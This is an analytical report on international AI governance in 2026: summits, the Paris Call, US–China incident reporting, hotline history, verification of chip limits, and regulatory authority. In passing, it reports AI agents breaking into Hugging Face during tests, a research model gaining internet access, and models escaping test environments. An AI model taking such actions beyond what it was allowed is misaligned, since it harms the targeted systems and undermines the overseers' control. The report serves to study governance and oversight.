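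Something similar happened with nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were supposed to get help with peaceful nuclear energy. Many developing countries later complained that export controls kept peaceful nuclear technology from them too.

In November, Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety at which Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together on regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. They also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, so they evidently considered access and safety compatible.

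The case for restricting dangerous capabilities is that poorer countries often have the weakest defenses. In 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals locked its government's computers. If anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, countries like these would be easy targets.

Pakistan's objection is strong against broad limits on chips, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or a translation service. It is weak against limits on helping people make biological weapons, because no school or hospital needs that help. Limits on AI hacking skills are harder to judge, because a bank can use the same skills to find its own security flaws. If rich countries keep the best hacking models to themselves, they should at least help poorer countries use them for defense.

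### The Paris Call

The call that Tokayev signed grew out of messages between Western leaders. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask for support and got the reply "We're in" within ten minutes. Støre complained that Trump seemed to care only about beating China. Carney proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. He once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among large economies but can't force countries to adopt them.

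*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day there were 21 countries (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders wanted compulsory testing before release, without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

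On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, lab executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The list was still open, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

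| Initiative in 2026 | Countries | Main aim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, July | 29 | Cooperation on developing and governing AI | Outside | Founder |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21, and the European Commission | Compulsory testing and possibly a new institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November | 9 on the Dutch list | Shared testing methods and incident alerts | Joined the talks but did not sign | Did not sign |

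The Paris signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test results and share information about serious incidents. Governments also promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering those stages makes the promise more useful than one limited to released models, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The phrase "within their control" exempts open-weight developers from having to shut down downloaded models, which they can't recall.

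But the developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the subjects that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

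### A global framework within a year?

At the end of the Barbados summit on November 23, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

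Guterres gave the Security Council more detail the next day, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate risks. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies to account as they do companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can take part, and a scientific panel to give them all the same evidence.

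The United States is the main obstacle to global control of AI. Trump and his science adviser both spoke against it at the UN in September. Trump preferred an agreement he reached with technology executives that month, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

The United States can veto a binding Security Council resolution and refuse to join a treaty. Other countries could still make an international framework affect American labs by writing it into their own laws and applying it to every model sold in their markets. But those laws would not restrict models that the labs used only in the United States.

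### How much leverage does the European Union have?

The European Union can already enforce rules on foreign labs that sell models there. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a large lab, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales, so losing the European market would probably hurt it more.

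Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission has much less power over a model in the lab, where some of the worst incidents have started, than over the same model once it is on sale.

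The investigations could also convince other labs that it is safer to keep quiet about such incidents. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure leniently and punishing concealment much more severely.

Blocking a model would also hurt European companies, which would lose a tool that their American competitors could still use. Labs can also choose to stay away. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation.

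In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. He was objecting to digital rules in general, not the AI Act specifically, but European governments still have to take the threat seriously because their data centers rely on American chips.

### Where does Russia stand?

In 2017, Vladimir Putin expressed an early version of the race narrative when he said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". But Russia has no lab close to the American or Chinese leaders, and the United States restricts Russian access to advanced chips. Russia has joined WAICO, an international AI organization where it faces no American or European opponents.

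Russia matters mainly as a nuclear power that can obstruct agreements. It has a Security Council veto, and it had opposed the kind of language on nuclear weapons that China accepted in 2024. That December, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. To get the binding treaty he wants on those weapons, Guterres would have to overcome Russian as well as American resistance.

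### Can other countries push the two leaders towards safety?

Small countries have helped to start arms control before. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. But the superpowers decided when there would be a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, after Washington and Moscow had agreed on a draft.

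A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few of the labs it was meant to restrain. By contrast, Canada and Norway led the campaign for a 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines that covered many countries that had made or used them, even though the United States, China and Russia stayed out.

A few countries control something both leaders need. The Netherlands, which signed the September call and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government could in theory demand safety commitments before allowing more exports, but it has used its export rules alongside American controls on China. It would find it very hard to use them against the United States, which supplies parts for ASML's machines and helps defend the Netherlands. Gulf states could attach safety conditions to the chips they buy, but Washington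 could sell those chips to someone else.

For now, most countries are mainly choosing between suppliers or buying from both. Their best opportunity to improve safety may be to do technical work that the United States and China haven't done. The two governments still haven't publicly defined a serious incident, while the Paris signatories have endorsed work on a common way to classify incidents. If OpenAI and Anthropic started using that system, American officials would have a tested definition to take to Beijing. Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and the United States and China are both members.

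## Which safety agreements can rivals accept while they compete?

Rivals can most easily accept agreements that leave their labs free to compete, such as warnings about accidents or exchanges of testing methods. Limits on the pace or scale of AI development would slow the race much more. But each country would have to give up more to accept them, and neither could yet be confident of catching the other if it cheated.

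The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 are among the easier agreements for rivals to accept. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls them "confidence-building measures", meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They include no enforcement or verification and don't change which country is ahead.

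### What would each agreement cost?

| Agreement | Cost to a country's competitive position | Secrets it could expose | Could the other side detect cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Low for closed labs, high for open-weight ones | Which abilities a government fears most | Yes if a lab publishes the weights, but not if its security is poor |
| Report incidents | Very low | Weak containment and unreleased models | Only if a victim notices or somebody leaks |
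| Exchange testing methods | Low | Weak points in a lab's safeguards | Hardly, since a country can hold back its best tests |
| Keep humans in control of military force | Low now, higher if AI learns to fight much faster than people | How weapons and command systems work, if anyone inspects them | Almost never before a war |
| Limit the pace or scale of AI development | High | Where a country's chips are and what they are doing | Partly, for very large data centers |

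China would give up more than the United States by agreeing to keep dangerous models from criminals. Such an agreement means not publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The leading American labs already keep their weights private, while Chinese labs use open weights to win users abroad.

The United States and China may find it easier to start with biological and nuclear weapons than with hacking. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* points out that neither government wants other groups to get help with such weapons. Hacking is more sensitive because Americans accuse China of breaking into their infrastructure and stealing technology.

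Exchanging testing methods has a good precedent. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The locks made a Soviet accident less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. In ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro also draws a comparison with nuclear safety and argues that the United States and China don't need the same laws to test AI together.

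Singer would have the governments discuss how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. He would keep two things out of those discussions: the prompts testers use to extract sensitive information, and specialist knowledge in fields like biology. China probably has something to offer in return. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his own company's.

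Rivals can easily promise to keep military force under human control, partly because the promise is so hard to check. For example, an air defense system might show an officer each target and wait for approval. A programmer could remove the wait overnight, and the launcher would look the same from a satellite. An officer who approves every target within two seconds would also technically satisfy the rule. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was easier to believe, because presidents want to make the decision to use them themselves anyway.

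### What counts as an AI incident?

The two governments haven't publicly defined the incidents they promised to report. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the AI policy think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh suggest including any single event in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, if the event endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. An undated proposal, *Incident reporting*, sets numerical thresholds instead: serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

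The two definitions give different answers for quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Karson and Koh | *Incident reporting* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face for five days (July 2026) | Arguable, depending on how large a response it needed | Only if the damage passed one of the thresholds |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access (September 2026) | Probably not | Probably not |
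| Criminals steal the weights of a powerful hacking model | Yes | Not until somebody does serious damage with it |
| A faulty AI agent costs one company $250,000 | No | Yes |

The broader definition covers theft better, because a warning is most useful before the thieves use the model. The numerical thresholds are easier to apply but much too low for a hotline between two superpowers. Ordinary software failures often cost more than $200,000, and officials who received daily alerts about them would soon stop reading the alerts.

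Neither definition clearly covers near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment but does no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near misses in its lessons from nine safety-critical industries. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and pilots can be frank because NASA doesn't regulate them. AI near misses rarely need an urgent call to Beijing, but specialists could compare them every few months without naming the labs.

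The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading labs, similarly separates continuous, informal "information sharing" from "incident reporting", which a specific event triggers. The United States and China probably need both, since a channel that officials use only in emergencies may not work when one occurs.

Warnings also need to be fast. *Incident reporting* would give governments 48 hours to issue one. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions in five days, so at an even pace they would have taken about 7,000 before a warning was due.

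### Who would report, and what would they want to hide?

Engineers at a lab would often be the first to notice an incident. They would have to tell their government, which would decide whether to tell the rival government. The rival government would then have to warn the companies in danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025) listed what labs had promised to tell governments. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to share information" about certain dangerous models. Both promises concerned what models could do, not accidents. A California law passed that September gave labs 15 days to report most serious incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government.

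Chinese companies have to report harmful deepfakes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, but they publish less than American companies do. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products. The organization campaigns for an American lead in AI, and its review doesn't show what Chinese companies tell their government in private, which matters more for an incident channel than what they publish.

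A government would have several reasons to stay silent about an escaped AI. An alert could reveal that a lab's containment had failed, or that the lab had a powerful model nobody knew about. If the government had discovered the incident by spying, the alert could also expose the spying. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. An AI that escaped and was caught inside its own country might leave no trace abroad, so it would be easier to hide than Chernobyl was.

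The most valuable message might be that an apparent attack was an accident. A 2024 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want China to know that the drone's actions were unintended. But a government that attacked on purpose could send the same message as an excuse. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts from the channel, which is sensible, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an act is hostile.

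To prove that an incident was an accident, a government might have to share a lab's internal records, which could contain commercial secrets. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that he had proposed the alert system to the Chinese government. OpenAI or Anthropic would understandably hesitate to send that government technical details. Chinese labs would have a similar worry about CAISI, the US testing center, because it works closely with their American competitors.

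A short standard form could solve much of this problem. To defend itself, a bank needs to know which addresses an attack comes from, which software flaws it uses, when it began and how to block it. It doesn't need the model's weights, its training method or the name of the lab. The form would be much less useful for convincing a suspicious general that the attack was an accident, so the governments might also need a technical expert they both trust to examine the records in private.

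### What can earlier hotlines teach?

The US–Soviet hotline shows that a direct line can help rivals who don't trust each other. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which Moscow supported Israel's enemies. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to help it. The line carried written messages, which gave both sides time to translate and think, and its operators tested it every hour. In 1971, the two countries also promised to warn each other immediately about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon.

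Hotlines between the United States and China have a much worse record. According to Karson and Koh, Beijing didn't answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Calls on the line between the two defense ministries require 48 hours' notice, and China didn't use it during the crises over Taiwan in 2022 and the spy balloon in 2023.

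Beijing seems to treat contact partly as a favor that it can withdraw when it is angry. It could stop using an AI channel for the same reason if an American model broke into Chinese networks. Karson and Koh would therefore put civilian agencies in charge and use the channel regularly for routine exchanges. Written alerts should help too, since a technician can act on one even if no minister is willing to talk.

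In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modeled on regular military talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and review incidents afterwards. Companies would take part in some of the groups. Lim and Kok write that the private sector is missing from the American proposal. The military talks are an imperfect model, though, because China canceled a round during the 2022 Taiwan crisis and didn't resume them until 2024.

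### Could anyone verify limits on AI development?

Inspectors can't see researchers' ideas, so most proposals for limiting AI development rely on counting and watching chips. A fairly complete system would have three parts:

1. Manufacturers record who receives each advanced chip.
2. Inspectors confirm that the chips are where their owners say they are.
3. Devices or records show what the chips have been computing.

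A chip's location can be checked by having it answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia wasn't in Beijing, but not whether it was in the right building.

The third part is much harder. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The lab would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a country secretly used 5% of its registered chips for a banned project, inspectors who checked 60 registered chips at random would have about a 95%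 chance of finding at least one used for that project (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). But they couldn't sample chips that were missing from the register.

| Method | How ready is it? | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Governments can use it now | Spread chips over many small sites |
| Chip register | Possible now if manufacturers cooperate | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
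| Location checks | Early versions exist | Disconnect or tamper with the chip |
| Visits to data centers | Possible now, with the host's permission | Move the banned work elsewhere |
| Monitoring devices and training records | Need more development and testing | Use chips that nobody monitors |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Possible now | Intimidate the staff |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 technical assessment by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. But many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested, so governments couldn't yet rely on devices to monitor what a rival's chips were doing. They could, however, start counting chips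 and visiting data centers fairly soon.

A large project is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. With cooling and other equipment, 50,000 advanced chips might use 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. But a fixed limit on computing power would become weaker every year as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, then after three years a lab could stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing as the limit allowed. A complete pause would be hard to verify because labs also run existing models to generate material for training new ones, which can look much like serving customers.

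Inspections would also expose secrets. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what came out of its gates, without going inside to study the designs. Inspectors could similarly count chips at the door of a data center, but they wouldn't see a finished model leave, because it would be sent over a network. To check models, they would need equipment that reported only whether a lab had followed the rules, and both countries would have to trust that it had no back door.

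Roussel and colleagues argue for a moratorium on superintelligence, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it could be unworkable without verification.

### Who has the expertise, and who has the authority?

Both governments also lack an institution that could negotiate and carry out a technical agreement. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test frontier models are not the ones with power.

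In the United States, CAISI has most of the testing expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but it can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days because of his connection with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in top-secret facilities since 2024, but it has no general responsibility for AI. Bessent has the president's confidence and leads the talks with China, but his department has few staff working on them and little experience with AI.

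On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that started to connect the two groups. It requires national security agencies to work with CAISI on a classified test of how well models can hack. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary. Some people in the industry dislike the secrecy, and others fear that the process will become a licensing system.

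The executive order helps Washington learn about dangerous models, but it may not help much with China. American officials can't easily agree with Beijing on which models are too dangerous if their own threshold is secret. The order also concentrates on hacking, one of the most sensitive subjects for the two countries to discuss. And government access before release comes too late if a model escapes during a test.

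In China, the CAC has the clearest authority over AI companies. It can require safety assessments before they offer their models to the public. But its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so an agency that helps control embarrassing news might have to share such news with Washington. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the CAC with the foreign ministry, which handles talks with other countries but can't test models or give orders to more powerful agencies.

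China's closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

The Asia Society says the Geneva talks collapsed mainly because they were staffed by generalists, but in Singer's account the Americans brought technical experts. The lack of institutions is also a weaker excuse for inaction than it seems, because in June the Trump administration was worried enough to use export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. A country can withdraw a model in an emergency on its own, but agreeing with a rival on how to test models will take specialists who stay in their jobs for years.

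### Do small agreements make the race respectable?

Critics fear that governments will use modest agreements to look responsible while their labs keep racing. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warns that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder", at which the two governments and the AI industry chose "ceremony over action". A hotline could also make leaders feel safer than they are and so take bigger risks.

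The history of nuclear testing gives this criticism some support. In August 1963, less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This protected people from radioactive fallout, and public pressure to end testing faded. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it.

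Supporters reply that rivals need practice with small promises before they can keep large ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued more convincingly that an alert system doesn't require trust, because both countries only have to recognize that they are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that an alert system was easily achievable but expected it to do little to reduce competition.

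Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who argued that faster AI development could make relations more stable, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But the value they place on AI for competition, she says, makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, rejecting the incident channel would leave the two countries with neither the channel nor a treaty limiting AI development.

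Small agreements are therefore worth having, but they lead to larger ones only if officials use them to prepare. An agreed definition of an incident would help inspectors decide what to look for, and testers who had compared methods could later judge whether a model broke a limit. The governments could also try out chip counting at one data center in each country, long before agreeing to any limits.
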